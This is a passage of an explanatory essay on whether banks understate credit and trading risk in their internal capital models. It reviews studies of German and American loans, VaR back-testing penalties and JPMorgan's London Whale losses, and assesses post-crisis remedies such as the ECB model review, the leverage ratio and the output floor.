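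Banks couldn't alter an approved model without the supervisor's permission, but they could influence some of its inputs. A loan officer might know that a company is about to lose its biggest customer, which last year's accounts won't show. If reporting this makes the loan more expensive for the bank, the officer has a reason to leave it out.

The finding about new loans could also arise without any misreporting. Suppose three banks honestly estimate a company's default probability at 0.5%, 1% and 1.5%, and the true figure is 1%. The bank with the lowest estimate needs the least capital, so it can offer the cheapest loan and win the business. Over many such loans, the winning banks will see twice as many defaults as they predicted. Economists call this a winner's curse. It fits the finding about new loans well but fits the finding about interest rates poorly, because the winning bank should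 charge less. Behn and colleagues could not rule it out as part of the explanation.

Banks may also have started with the portfolios whose models made their loans look safest, in which case the early models weren't typical. Comparing loans to the same company shows that the early portfolios didn't get lower estimates just because they contained safer borrowers, but it doesn't rule out this kind of selection. Behn and colleagues doubt that it happened, partly because supervisors checked the models before approving them. The approved models were slightly better than the others at distinguishing companies that would default from those that wouldn't. They ranked borrowers well but underestimated the general level of risk.

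A separate test avoids the selection problem by using only loans covered by internal models. For the same company in the same year, banks with less capital reported lower default probabilities, as did banks that relied more on lending income. Among banks with capital ratios above 16.7%, the underestimation disappeared and even reversed. Larger banks understated risk less than smaller ones, which doesn't fit the idea that the most sophisticated banks were best at exploiting the rules. But larger banks may have saved capital in other ways, such as through the extra estimates the advanced rules allow.

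Loans under the advanced rules had lower risk weights and higher losses than loans under the foundation rules, even though the advanced rules gave banks more freedom. This is evidence against blaming the rules for being too rigid, on the grounds that banks had to stick with approved models even when conditions changed. Behn and colleagues say they are not accusing the banks of outright fraud.

### Banks that share a loan

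Large companies often borrow from a syndicate, a group of banks that each provide part of one loan. Each bank that uses internal models makes its own estimate of the borrower's default probability, and American supervisors collect these estimates every quarter. Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, found that syndicate members with less capital reported lower risk.

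The 2014 draft, *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, covers 15 banks and almost 15,000 loans between 2010 and 2013. It compares each bank's estimate of default probability with the median estimate in the loan's syndicate. One bank's estimates were on average 25% below the median, and another's were 69% above it. A bank whose capital ratio was one percentage point lower reported default probabilities about 0.07 percentage points lower. Across whole loan portfolios, the gap in estimates between low-capital and high-capital banks could reach one percentage point. Cutting an estimate from 1.5% to 0.8% lowers the loan's risk weight from about 90% to 75%.

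Because the banks were all judging the same borrower in the same quarter, differences between portfolios can't explain the result. Reverse causation can't explain it either, since reporting less risk raises a bank's capital ratio, which would link low risk estimates to high capital ratios. But a bold bank might hold little capital and also be sincerely optimistic about its borrowers. Plosser and Santos therefore compared each bank with itself over time, and found that its risk estimates were lower when its capital ratio was lower. This rules out permanent differences in optimism between banks, but a bank's optimism could still have changed over time.

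Some banks may also join only syndicates whose borrowers they consider unusually safe. Banks that arrange a syndicate are less free to choose this way, because they have a relationship with the borrower and earn fees from the deal. Among these banks, the link between capital and reported risk just after the loan was made was stronger than in the full sample. The risk estimates of banks with little capital were also worse at explaining the interest rates those banks charged. This suggests that these banks priced loans using information that they left out of their risk estimates, although only eight banks had enough loans for the comparison.

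Plosser and Santos did not compare the estimates with actual defaults, so they can't say which banks were right. If the whole syndicate was too pessimistic, the bank with the lowest estimate may have been the most accurate. Some banks were also still in a trial period, when their estimates did not yet determine their capital requirements.

In Germany the understatement was greatest for the safest borrowers, whereas in the American syndicates the effect of low capital was greatest for the riskiest. Both teams attribute their finding to the shape of the risk-weight curve. Behn and colleagues reason that a small cut in the estimate saves the most capital on a safe loan, and Plosser and Santos that a risky loan needs a bigger cut to save the same amount. If either result would have counted as evidence of strategic reporting, neither is a very demanding test of that hypothesis. Some of the disagreement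 probably arises because the German study mainly compares estimates in proportional terms and the American one in percentage points. Cutting an estimate of 0.1% by half lowers it by only 0.05 percentage points, while cutting an estimate of 5% by a tenth lowers it by 0.5.

A more telling American finding is that the link between low capital and low risk estimates was stronger for privately owned borrowers than for public ones. Outsiders know less about private companies, so a bank can choose its estimate more freely and others are less likely to contradict it.

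### Before and after approval in 21 countries

*The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights* (Mariathasan and Merrouche, 2013) looked at whole banks instead of individual loans. It followed 115 banks in 21 countries from 2004 to 2010, all of which eventually received approval to use internal models for their loans. After approval, a bank's average risk weight fell by about 2.9 percentage points. For the average bank, that meant a drop from 51.5% to 48.6%, enough to raise its capital ratio from 10.57% to 11.21% without adding any capital.

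The fall isn't suspicious in itself, because regulators had intended banks that used internal models to need somewhat less capital, partly to repay them for the cost of building the models. Mariathasan and Merrouche consider four explanations: banks moved into safer assets, the new models measured risk more accurately, the models contained honest mistakes, or banks manipulated the models.

The test of whether banks moved into safer assets is inconclusive. Few banks published a detailed breakdown of their loans, so the sample shrank to 148 yearly observations, and in the fullest version of the test the effect of approval was no longer statistically significant. The effect at weakly capitalised banks remained significant, both in that version and in the larger sample under different definitions of weak capitalisation.

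But risk weights may have fallen more at these banks for an honest reason. Mariathasan and Merrouche classified banks by their capital as a share of total assets. A bank full of safe mortgages can reasonably operate with a low share, and it stands to gain most from a more accurate measure of risk. A larger fall in its risk weights would then be what the reform intended.

Evidence from banks that failed, or that needed a rescue or forced merger, is harder to explain in this way. Reported risk rose beforehand, as one would expect, at banks that hadn't adopted internal models. It didn't rise at banks that had adopted them, and it fell at those that were weakly capitalised. These banks were not safer than they had been under the old rules.

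Mariathasan and Merrouche tried to separate mistakes from manipulation by looking at supervision, arguing that closer scrutiny should discourage manipulation but do little about honest errors. Risk weights fell less in countries with stronger rules on external audits, and fell more where a supervisor had many banks with internal models to oversee. This fits manipulation, but good auditors can also catch honest errors, and countries with strict auditing differ from others in many ways. They also found no rise in bad loans at weakly capitalised banks after regulators approved their models, which suggests that those banks could still judge borrowers accurately, though they acknowledge that weak banks may be slower to admit that a loan has gone bad.

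### Trading risk and loan estimates

Abbassi and Schmidt (2018), in *A comprehensive view on risk reporting*, found that banks with more trading risk reported lower default probabilities on their loans, even though a bank's trading risk has nothing to do with whether a borrower is likely to default. They studied 38 German banks with internal models and 17,339 companies that borrowed from at least two of them. When a bank's trading risk was one standard deviation higher, the default probability it reported was 0.03 percentage points lower, and the risk weight was about 3.6 percentage points lower.

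The effect appeared only at banks using the advanced rules and was strongest at those with the lowest capital ratios. It was also stronger for borrowers with little public information available. Trading risk uses up capital, so a bank short of capital can take more trading risk if it reports its loans as safer than they are.

There is no obvious reason why honest errors in loan models would grow with a bank's trading risk, so this is one of the harder findings to explain innocently. But banks with large trading operations may build their loan models differently. For example, a bank may legitimately base its estimates on current conditions or on an average over the business cycle, and the two methods can give quite different figures for the same company. Abbassi and Schmidt see no abuse in their results and describe the banks as using discretion that supervisors allowed. Their main results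 also rely on the same German loan register and years as the study by Behn and colleagues, so they are not fully independent confirmation of it.

### The case for the banks

If banks understate credit risk, the problem may be concentrated in a minority of them. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, also used American syndicated loans and found few banks whose default probabilities were systematically low. Banks differed more consistently in how much they expected to lose after a default. Similarly, in the 2014 draft by Plosser and Santos, only three of the 15 banks were below the syndicate median on average.

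The Basel Committee, the group of supervisors that writes the international capital rules, compared risk weights across banks in 2013. It attributed up to three-quarters of the variation to differences in what the banks owned, and the rest to differences in practice among banks and national supervisors. The Committee also asked 32 large banks to assess the same borrowers. Their answers differed enough to move a 10% capital ratio up or down by as much as 2 percentage points, though most banks were within 1 point.

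The three-quarters figure is good evidence that risk weights contain real information, but it provides little evidence about whether they are too low overall. Suppose the correct risk weights for two banks are 40% and 60%, but both banks understate their risk by a quarter and report 30% and 45%. The difference between the reported weights still comes entirely from a real difference in risk, yet both banks have too little capital. Because comparing banks with each other can't reveal an error they all share, researchers need to compare the banks' estimates with actual defaults, as Behn and colleagues did.

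The most direct challenge comes from *The Uses (and Abuses) of Modelling Adjustments* (2016), a study of changes banks had made to their models, which the banks' trade association, the Association for Financial Markets in Europe, commissioned from the consultancy Europe Economics. If banks were gaming the rules, those with little capital or a high cost of capital should have made more changes that reduced their risk-weighted assets. Europe Economics found no such link. It accepted that an individual bank might manipulate its models, but considered its results "wholly inconsistent" with manipulation being common practice.

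The study's sponsor had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the study's method is a bigger problem. In Germany, the understatement came mainly from new loans under models that supervisors had already approved. A bank can understate risk without adjusting its model if it enters information that makes borrowers look safer, or if it wins business from borrowers whose risk it underestimates. Europe Economics could therefore be right that banks rarely adjusted their models strategically, and the banks' estimates could still be too low.

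Europe Economics also point out that banks can have good reasons to disagree. One bank may be better than another at recovering money from a company in difficulty, so it should expect smaller losses. This can justify differences in expected losses but not in default probabilities, which should be about the same whichever bank makes the estimate.

In German loans, American syndicated loans and the international sample, the lowest risk estimates tend to come from banks that are short of capital. Honest error can make estimates wrong, and a recession can make many of them wrong in the same direction, but neither easily explains this pattern. The pattern shows only that incentives affect the estimates, since wishful thinking would produce much the same result as lying.

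### Why supervisors didn't notice

German banks had to check their models against actual defaults every year, and supervisors could demand changes. Yet even an understatement as large as the one in the safest group can be hard to detect in a single model. Suppose a model covers 500 companies and gives each a default probability of 0.06%, when the true figure is 0.53%. If defaults are independent, there is about a 26% chance that no more than one company will default in a year. A single default would be weak evidence against the model, because it would happen about a quarter of the time even if the model were right. In practice, defaults tend to cluster, so a supervisor who sees several in one year has to consider whether it was just a bad year.

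With 5,000 companies the same error would be obvious, because the model would predict 3 defaults and about 27 would occur. But supervisors were assessing hundreds of models one at a time, and they didn't see the interest rates that might have made them suspicious. Behn and colleagues could see the pattern in Germany because they had pooled nearly 240,000 yearly observations of loans under internal models. They say their results are also consistent with supervisors having been too close to the banks, and they can't tell which explanation is right. The European Central Bank began its own review of banks' models in 2017, ten years after the first German portfolios switched to internal models.

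## Evidence from trading desks, where risk estimates can be checked within days

A bank that underestimates the risk of a loan may not find out for years. It can find out much sooner if it underestimates the risk on its trading desks, which buy and sell shares, bonds, currencies and derivatives. Each day a large bank estimates how much its trading positions could lose, and by the next evening it knows what they gained or lost. It can therefore check its trading model about 250 times a year, far more often than it can check a loan model.

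The standard estimate is value-at-risk, or VaR, the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only 1 trading day in 100. A desk with a VaR of $10 million should lose more than that on two or three days a year. VaR does not measure how much more the desk might lose on those days. Under rules that the Basel Committee agreed in 1996, banks can use their own VaR models to calculate the capital they need for their trading.

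### The back-test and its penalty

An exception is a day when the loss is larger than the VaR. Under the Basel Committee's *MAR99 Application guidance*, supervisors count a bank's exceptions every quarter over the previous 12 months. Up to four exceptions put a bank in the green zone, five to nine in the yellow zone, and ten or more in the red zone.

The capital requirement is roughly the bank's ten-day VaR times a multiplier. The multiplier is 3 in the green zone, rises from 3.4 to 3.85 across the yellow zone, and reaches 4 in the red zone. A bank in the yellow zone can avoid the increase if it persuades its supervisor that the model is sound and the exceptions were bad luck. The increase is almost automatic in the red zone.

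A bank that understates its VaR by more than a quarter needs less capital than if it had reported honestly, even at the maximum multiplier, because exceptions can raise the multiplier by at most a third, from 3 to 4. For example, a desk with a true VaR of 15 needs 3 × 15 = 45 of capital if it reports honestly and stays in the green zone. If it reports 10, it needs 30 at first, and 4 × 10 = 40 once enough exceptions have accumulated to raise the multiplier to 4.

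Smaller understatements can also benefit a bank, because the back-test often misses them. The table below shows the average outcome for a bank whose true VaR is 100, assuming its daily results follow a bell curve and supervisors apply every increase set out in the guidelines.

| VaR the bank reports | Exceptions expected in a year | Chance of staying in the green zone | Average capital requirement |
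|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 89% | 305 |
| 88 | 5 | 44% | 293 |
| 81 | 7.5 | 13% | 294 |
| 67 | 15 | Below 0.1% | 266 |

The honest bank pays slightly more than 300 because bad luck sometimes puts it in the yellow zone. It pays more than any of the banks that understate their risk.

This is because the Committee chose increases just large enough to bring an inaccurate model back to the 1-in-100 standard. They roughly recover the missing capital but add no further penalty. In Kaplow and Shavell's terms, a sanction that only takes back the gain can't deter anyone who has a chance of escaping it. The Committee limited the increases because no cut-off reliably separates accurate models from inaccurate ones, and it did not want to punish banks for bad luck.

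The penalty also comes late, because the multiplier rises only after exceptions build up. This delay most helps a bank that is short of capital now but hopes to have more in a year.

Supervisors can also withdraw their approval of the model, which is a stronger penalty than the multiplier. The bank must then use the standardised approach, which usually requires more capital. A desk that reported a VaR of 10 instead of 15 would have about 15 exceptions a year, enough to start an investigation, so the threat of losing the model may well deter it even though the multiplier doesn't. The threat is much weaker for a bank that understates its VaR by 10 or 15%.

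The newer rules in the Basel Committee's *MAR32 Internal models approach* set the multiplier between 1.5 and 2. The largest possible increase is still a third of the starting multiplier. Sizova describes the change as halving the penalties, but the starting multiplier has halved too. A more important change is that a single trading desk with more than 12 exceptions in a year must now move to the standardised approach, whereas losing the model was previously only a threat.

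Sizova also used records of when banks revised their models to study how they responded to the older penalties. Banks with more exceptions were only slightly more likely to switch to a model that required more capital, and the replacement models later performed worse.

### Exceptions at banks short of capital

If banks respond to these incentives, their VaR should be least reliable when capital is scarce. *The strategic under-reporting of bank risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) tested this with figures collected by hand from the public filings of 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe. The data contain 497 observations between 2002 and 2013, each covering one bank in one quarter.

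With about 63 trading days in a quarter, an accurate model should produce 0.63 exceptions. The average was 0.54, which looks excellent. But it combines 0.09 exceptions per quarter in 2002–2006, 1.52 in 2007–2009 and 0.15 in 2010–2013. Banks overstated their trading risk in calm years and badly understated it in the financial crisis. (Some of the caution in calm years may be an illusion, because trading results can include fees, and the Basel Committee warns that fee income can hide a model's faults.)

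Begley and colleagues then compared each bank with its own average and with other banks in the same quarter. When a bank's equity was one standard deviation lower at the start of a quarter, it had 1.17 more exceptions during that quarter, an increase of more than twice the average number of exceptions. They measured equity as a share of total assets rather than using the regulatory capital ratio, because a low VaR automatically improves the regulatory ratio.

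For a typical bank in the sample, a one-standard-deviation fall in equity is large, from about 5.6% of assets to 3.4%. Begley and colleagues estimate, with some simplifying assumptions, that a bank in this position understated its VaR by about 20%. In 2008 the capital requirement for trading averaged 4.1% of the banks' main regulatory capital, so cutting it by a fifth would have freed less than 1% of that capital at the average bank. At the bank with the largest requirement, 13.3%, it would have freed closer to 3%.

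The effect was stronger where the saving mattered more. It was more than twice as large at banks with above-average trading risk before the crisis, and nearly twice as large after a bank's share price fell by at least 5% in a quarter, when selling new shares is unattractive. It also grew when the whole financial system was under stress, which is when supervisors most needed accurate figures from weak banks. In the last quarter of 2008, just after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, a bank with equity one standard deviation lower had 4.35 more exceptions, against about one more in other quarters.

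### Incentives or bad models?

Trading data make it easier than loan data to check whether banks report their risk accurately. A bank that takes more risk should report a higher VaR but still have an exception on only 1 day in 100. A reckless bank and a cautious one should therefore have the same number of exceptions if both report accurately, so researchers don't need to know how risky either portfolio was. In the loan studies, researchers had to find two banks lending to the same company to get a comparable figure.

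Comparing each bank with itself also accounts for some banks being worse at modelling than others, and comparing banks within a quarter accounts for market shocks that surprised everybody. Neither comparison rules out that a bank's model got worse at the same time as its equity fell, which could easily have happened in the crisis. A bank with large holdings of mortgage securities would have lost capital as their prices collapsed, and its model, trained on data from calmer years, would have kept underestimating how far they could fall.

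Begley and colleagues used the line between the green and yellow zones to separate the two explanations. The fifth exception in a year adds 0.4 to the multiplier and prompts the supervisor to examine the model. Each of the next five adds only 0.1 or 0.15. A bank just below the line therefore has a strong reason to report cautiously to stay there, while a bank already over it has less reason to avoid another exception. Model quality shouldn't differ much between banks with three recent exceptions and banks with four.

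Begley and colleagues sorted banks by their number of exceptions in the previous three quarters. Banks with two or three could expect to finish the year in the green zone, and averaged 0.50 exceptions in the next quarter. Banks with four to seven could expect to finish in the yellow zone, and averaged 2.48, almost five times as many. Low equity also had a stronger effect on the yellow side of the line between the zones. When they moved the line to other, arbitrary numbers of exceptions, they found no meaningful difference between the two sides.

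This is clever, but the "almost five times" estimate is less certain than it sounds. Only 24 of the 445 observations in this part of the study were on the yellow side. Exceptions also tend to cluster, because volatile markets stay volatile for a while, so a bank with six recent exceptions would probably have more next quarter than a bank with two even if nobody responded to the penalty. With only 24 observations on the yellow side, it is hard to tell whether exceptions jump suddenly at the line or rise gradually. After allowing for equity, bank and quarter, the gap between the two groups shrinks from about two exceptions to a little over one.

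The other weakness is that the result depends on a single crisis. When Begley and colleagues excluded mid-2007 to the end of 2009, the link between low equity and exceptions was no longer distinguishable from zero in their preferred comparison. The theory partly predicts this, since capital was less scarce in other years and there were few exceptions to study. But the same pattern would appear if unprepared banks had bad models in the crisis and adequate ones the rest of the time.

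Several checks count against that innocent explanation. The result held without data from 2007, the year in which banks were most likely to be caught by surprise. It also held after controlling for how closely each bank's share price followed mortgage securities and for the bank's exceptions in earlier quarters, which should pick up an outdated model. About 70% of the banks showed the pattern individually, so one or two disasters didn't create it. Honest error is still possible, but the models would have to have deteriorated when equity was low, for reasons these checks didn't capture, and deteriorated more at banks with more to gain.

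Begley and colleagues also found evidence, though statistically fairly weak, of how banks did it. VaR should rise after markets have been volatile, but it rose less at banks with low equity. This suggests that these banks were using their freedom to choose how much past volatility to feed into the model.

### Which choices lower the reported risk

In *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova studied those choices directly, using descriptions that 17 large banks published of their own models between 2002 and 2019. The rules allowed all of the options they studied.

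One choice is how to generate the possible market movements. Historical simulation replays movements from the recent past, while Monte Carlo simulation generates a large number of random ones. Monte Carlo covers more possibilities, including some that haven't happened recently. By the most cautious estimate, banks that used it reported a VaR about 10% higher.

Banks also choose how to estimate risk over the ten-day period that the capital rules use. They can model ten days directly, or model one day and multiply by the square root of ten, about 3.2. Banks that scaled up reported about 13% more risk. This goes against the textbook concern that scaling understates risk, but a direct ten-day calculation assumes that the bank holds the same positions throughout, while a busy trading desk changes its positions during that time.

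The largest difference came from how much history the model used. The rules require at least one year of data, and banks that used more reported about 50% more risk. This figure is somewhat doubtful because almost no bank changed the length of its history during the study, so Mariathasan and colleagues could only compare different banks, which may differ in many other ways. The banks with longer histories also had about 38% more exceptions, though more conservative models should have had fewer. Most of the extra exceptions came in 2008 and 2009, when years of calm data made models slow to react.

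The softer choices rarely led to penalties. Banks that didn't use Monte Carlo had more exceptions, for example, but banks across the sample averaged only 0.35 per quarter, and a bank needs about 1.25 per quarter to reach the yellow zone. Most banks were well inside the green zone most of the time, so they could lower their VaR considerably before the back-test had any effect.

Banks with low equity were about 30% less likely to make the conservative modelling choices. The published version, *Strategic Risk Modelling by Banks* (Merrouche, Mariathasan and Sizova, 2026), adds that banks with a less conservative simulation method had more actual market risk but reported less of it. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that they chose a simpler method because their trading was simpler.

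Supervision seems to have made some difference. The conference version also covers 252 larger model changes that needed a supervisor's approval. Roughly 60% of them lowered the capital requirement. Banks with low equity were less likely than others to move to a stricter model, but no more likely to get a looser one approved. Mariathasan and colleagues suggest that weak banks asked for looser models more often and that supervisors turned them down. But they didn't observe the rejected applications, so weak banks may never have applied for looser ones.

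### The London Whale

Statistics can show that reported risk falls when banks gain from lowering it, but not what people inside the bank were thinking. Their thinking is best documented in the case of JPMorgan's 2012 loss on credit derivatives. *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, reconstructs the case from internal emails, recorded calls and interviews.

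The trades belonged to the bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested deposits the bank had not lent out. Its London traders had built positions in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default. The positions were so large that rivals nicknamed one trader, Bruno Iksil, the London Whale.

JPMorgan had internal limits on VaR, measured as the level that daily losses should exceed on 1 day in 20. In mid-January 2012 the office exceeded its own $95 million limit and pushed the whole bank over its $125 million limit for four days. Chief executive Jamie Dimon approved a temporary increase in the bank-wide limit to $140 million. At the end of the month the office switched to a new VaR model, which cut its reported risk by about half and ended the breach, although the traders had not reduced their positions. They roughly tripled them over the first quarter,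 from $51 billion to $157 billion.

The office had started work on the new model in 2011, before the breach, and staff argued that the old one overstated the risk. But the breach made approval urgent. The model ran on spreadsheets into which someone had to copy data by hand. The bank's internal reviewers approved it on the understanding that the office would automate this step, which it never did. JPMorgan's own investigation later found that one formula divided by the sum of two numbers where the designer had meant to divide by their average. Because the sum is twice the average, the mistake probably halved the volatility in that part of the calculation. The incentives could have mattered even if the error was accidental, because the traders would have looked much harder for a mistake that doubled their VaR.

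On 10 April the portfolio lost about $400 million in a day. Three days later JPMorgan reported that the office's average VaR for the first quarter had been $67 million. In May it went back to the old model and corrected the figure to $129 million. The losses eventually reached at least $6.2 billion. A simple count of exceptions would have given the 10 April loss the same weight as any other loss above the VaR, although the Basel Committee advises supervisors to worry more about large losses.

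Even a correct VaR might not have prevented the losses. The office breached its risk limits more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012, and managers mostly tolerated the breaches or raised the limits. The bank's regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, received reports of both the VaR breach and the new model but did not ask why the office's reported risk had suddenly halved.

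## Limits supervisors placed on banks' own models

Since the financial crisis, supervisors who suspect that banks' models understate risk have inspected the models more closely, restricted what banks may model, and set minimum requirements that rely less on the models. The most contested minimum among governments is the output floor, which most of them have yet to apply in full.

### Closer review

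The largest inspection was the European Central Bank's targeted review of internal models, which ran from 2016 to 2021. The ECB had taken over supervision of the euro zone's largest banks in 2014 and inherited many models that national supervisors had approved. According to the ECB (2021), it carried out 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks between 2017 and 2019. It recorded more than 5,000 findings and judged that roughly a third had a material effect on a bank's capital requirement, governance or risk control.

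Banks kept their models but had to correct the faults by set deadlines. The ECB reported that this raised risk-weighted assets for the models it had examined by about €275 billion, or 12%. At a requirement of 8%, banks would need another €22 billion of capital. Arnal and Lannoo put the effect on the banks' main capital ratio at about 0.7 percentage points.

The weakest part of the loan models was the estimate of how much a bank loses after a default. The ECB found serious weaknesses there in almost every investigation of a loan model. Firestone and Rezende had also found that American banks disagreed more consistently about these losses than about default probabilities. Losses are hard to check because a bank may spend years recovering money from a borrower that has defaulted.

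Reuters' *ECB finds top euro zone banks underreport risk* (2021) described the €275 billion as underreporting. The direction of the correction is some evidence of bias, because random errors should have made some requirements too high and others too low. But supervisors have more reason to correct a model that sets capital requirements too low than one that sets them too high. They may also require extra capital because a bank's data are poor, without knowing whether its estimate is wrong. So the true understatement could be smaller or larger than 12%.

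The figure is far below the 76% of extra capital that Behn and colleagues calculated for unsecured German company loans, but the two aren't really comparable. Behn and colleagues compared estimates with actual defaults in and after a recession, while the ECB checked whether models followed the rules in calmer years.

The ECB's review is also evidence about national supervision, because the same banks reported more risk after tougher scrutiny. This is more direct evidence that scrutiny matters than Mariathasan and Merrouche had, since they had to compare different countries to judge the effect of strict rules. The review doesn't show that national supervisors had been lenient on purpose, as Colliard's model allows, because two hundred on-site investigations would probably have found faults that routine supervision missed, whoever carried them out.

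A deputy head of the French banking supervisor argues that the review and later repairs to loan models have already dealt with unjustified differences in risk weights (Alexander, 2026, *Senior French bank regulator calls for output floor reforms*). Arnal and Lannoo reply that substantial differences remained after this intensive supervision. Both sides are talking mainly about differences between banks, but a review can make banks' models agree with each other and still leave all of them too optimistic.

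### Restricting what banks can model

Even an honest bank can't build a good model of borrowers who almost never default, because it has too few defaults to learn from. The 2017 agreement that completed Basel III, the rules written after the financial crisis, therefore reduced what banks may model. Arnal and Lannoo explain that banks can no longer use the advanced rules for companies with annual revenue above €500 million, other banks or financial institutions. They can still use the foundation rules, under which regulators set the loss estimates. For company shares, they must use the standardised approach. The Basel Committee also replaced banks' models of operational risk, such as losses from fraud or failed computer systems, with a standard formula.

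For large borrowers, these restrictions remove the estimates that worried the ECB most. Banks still estimate the probability of default themselves, and researchers in Germany and the United States found that these estimates were lower when banks had more to gain.

The new rules also set minimum values for the estimates that banks feed into the formula, The Edge Singapore reports. These minimums rule out the lowest estimates but may do little about ordinary understatement. The German borrowers that looked safest had a reported default probability of about 0.06% and an actual default rate of about 0.53%. A minimum of 0.1% would raise the capital needed for an unsecured loan of 100 from 1.9 to about 2.5, while the actual default rate would require 6.1. A much higher minimum would close more of the gap but would also treat every truly safe borrower as risky.

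### The leverage ratio

Basel III's leverage ratio requires a bank's Tier 1 capital, which is mostly owners' money, to be at least 3% of its total assets plus certain other commitments, however risky they are. The bank must also meet the risk-based rules in the Basel Committee's *Risk-based capital requirements*, which call for Tier 1 capital of at least 6% of risk-weighted assets.

Suppose a bank has assets of 1,000 with a true average risk weight of 60%. Its risk-weighted assets are 600, so it needs Tier 1 capital of 36. If its model understates the average risk weight as 40%, the risk-based requirement falls to 24, but the leverage ratio still requires 30. Understating its risk therefore lowers the bank's required capital by 6 instead of 12, and cutting the estimate further would not lower it any more.

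With these minimums, the leverage ratio is the stricter rule when a bank's average risk weight is below 50%. (Banks must also hold buffers above the minimums, which change the exact figure.) A bank full of sound mortgages, with a true average risk weight of 30%, would need 18 in capital under the risk-based rule, but the leverage ratio requires 30. The bank could replace its safest loans with riskier ones until the average reached 50% without needing more capital.

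This is the main weakness of the leverage ratio. Colliard also objects that it makes the safest banks lend less. But a bank can't lower the requirement by choosing a different risk model, and supervisors don't need to know which model is right.

### The output floor

The output floor also limits the benefit of a low estimate, but it takes some account of risk. A bank calculates its risk-weighted assets twice, once with its approved internal models and once using only the standardised approach. The total that counts is

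max(M, 0.725 × S)

where M is the total using the bank's models and S is the total under the standardised approach. A mortgage still needs less capital than a risky company loan, because regulators give it a lower standardised weight. The Basel Committee (2017) said that the reforms were meant to restore credibility in the calculation of risk-weighted assets.

The Committee illustrates the rule with a bank that has three classes of loans and similar assets but no approved model for one of them.

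| | Using the bank's models | Standardised approach |
|---|---|---|
| Asset class A | 45 | 80 |
| Asset class B | 5 | 32 |
| Asset class C (not modelled) | 12 | 12 |
| Trading risk | 2 | 4 |
| Operational risk (not modelled) | 12 | 12 |
| Total risk-weighted assets | 76 | 140 |

The floor is 72.5% of 140, or 101.5. The bank must use this figure because it is higher than 76. Arnal and Lannoo calculate that, at a requirement of 8%, the bank needs capital of 8.12 instead of 6.08. Without internal models it would need 11.2, so it still benefits from them. If the bank has capital of 10, the floor lowers its reported capital ratio from 13.2% to 9.9% without changing its loans or capital.

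The floor reduces how much capital a bank can save by understating risk. Suppose an accurate model would have given 120, and the bank reports 76. The understatement saves the bank 3.52 of capital without the floor and 1.48 with it. With the floor, reporting 60 or 50 would save no more than reporting 76.

The floor has no effect on a bank that stays above it. A bank that reports 102 when an accurate model would have given 130 saves 2.24 in capital without reaching the floor. The rule limits the total benefit of understatement but doesn't penalise it, so a bank with room above the floor has as much reason as before to lower its estimates.

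The floor also applies to the bank's total and not to each type of asset, so a bank can keep a badly understated estimate for one portfolio if its other estimates are high enough. In the Committee's example, the model gives asset class B less than a sixth of its standardised weight. If the model gave class A 71 instead of 45, the total would be 102 and the floor would have no effect, even though the estimate for class B would be just as low.

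The floor also doesn't correct the models. A bank that believes its own low estimates of risk will keep using them to decide whom to lend to and what interest to charge. The floor means the bank will have more capital when the losses come, but it doesn't prevent the bad loans. The calculation may still help supervisors by giving them a second figure to compare with the one from each bank's model. If the gap between the two suddenly widened, supervisors would have good reason to ask questions.

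### Safe banks, riskier loans and crude weights

European banks complain that the floor penalises them for making safe loans. According to the European Commission staff's *Competitiveness of the banking sector and the single market in banking* (2026), the issue matters more in Europe because banks there tend to keep mortgages and company loans, while American banks pass many mortgages on to government-sponsored companies. Mortgages have low modelled weights, so keeping them brings a bank closer to the floor.

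This argument clearly has some merit. A bank whose loans really are safe must hold more capital than an accurate model would require, and no formula based on M and S can distinguish it from a bank that has understated its risk. But low estimates also deserve the most suspicion, as the German company loans showed. Arnal and Lannoo cite a Basel Committee study in which banks' average risk weights for mortgages ranged from 5% to 80%. The mortgages surely differed in risk, but those differences are unlikely to explain the whole range.

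It is also unclear how many banks the floor will affect. Commission staff cite a 2024 report by the European Banking Authority, the EU agency that helps write banking rules, which found that either the floor or the leverage ratio would constrain nearly 80% of EU banks once the rules fully apply. That figure includes banks that the leverage ratio would constrain, so it is a poor guide to the cost of the floor. The staff also cite more recent work by ECB supervisors, which suggests that the floor itself may bind about 20 of the large banks the ECB supervises. There are 111 such banks, according to the European Commission's *Competitiveness of the Banking Sector and the Single Market in Banking* (2026), the policy paper that the staff document accompanies.

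The full output floor would add about €500 billion to EU banks' risk-weighted assets by 2033, an average rise of 8% (Walker, 2025, *EU banks face €500bn RWAs surge from full output floor*). But banks can often meet a higher requirement from capital they already have. Arnal and Lannoo report that the EU's Basel III rules as a whole would leave only a small capital shortfall across the sector, and that there is no evidence that capital requirements have restricted lending by euro zone banks.

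A more theoretical objection is that the floor may encourage banks to take more risk. Consider two companies with a standardised risk weight of 100%. A bank's model gives one of them 30% and the other 90%. If the floor doesn't apply, a loan of 100 needs capital of 2.4 for the safer company and 7.2 for the riskier one. At a bank already at the floor, either loan adds 72.5 to its risk-weighted assets and needs capital of 5.8. The safer loan now needs more capital and the riskier one less, so a bank that can charge the riskier company more interest has a reason to lend to it instead.

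This incentive lasts only until the model determines the requirement again. In the Committee's example, that happens once the bank has replaced enough safe loans with risky ones to raise its modelled total from 76 to 101.5. Its capital then equals 8% of its modelled risk, as it would without a floor. The shift can therefore remove the extra safety that the floor provides, but if the model is accurate, it can't leave the bank with less capital for its risk than the old rules allowed. The safe loans might go to banks above the floor, or to private credit funds that don't face the same rules. It is too early to know how much of this will happen, since the floor is still low in most places.

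The floor's usefulness also depends on how accurate the standardised weights are. Critics cited by Commission staff say that the Basel Committee set these weights using only American data, although European banks have different products and customers. Most European companies have no credit rating, which makes it harder for a standard rule to separate strong borrowers from weak ones.

Standardised weights that are too low are more dangerous than weights that are too high, which are the ones banks complain about. Suppose the bank in the example had unusually risky loans and an accurate model would have given 160 instead of the standardised 140. The bank could still report 101.5 and hold 4.68 less capital than the accurate model would require. The leverage ratio helps here because it uses neither the regulator's risk weights nor the bank's, which is a reasonable argument for having both rules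 even though they overlap.

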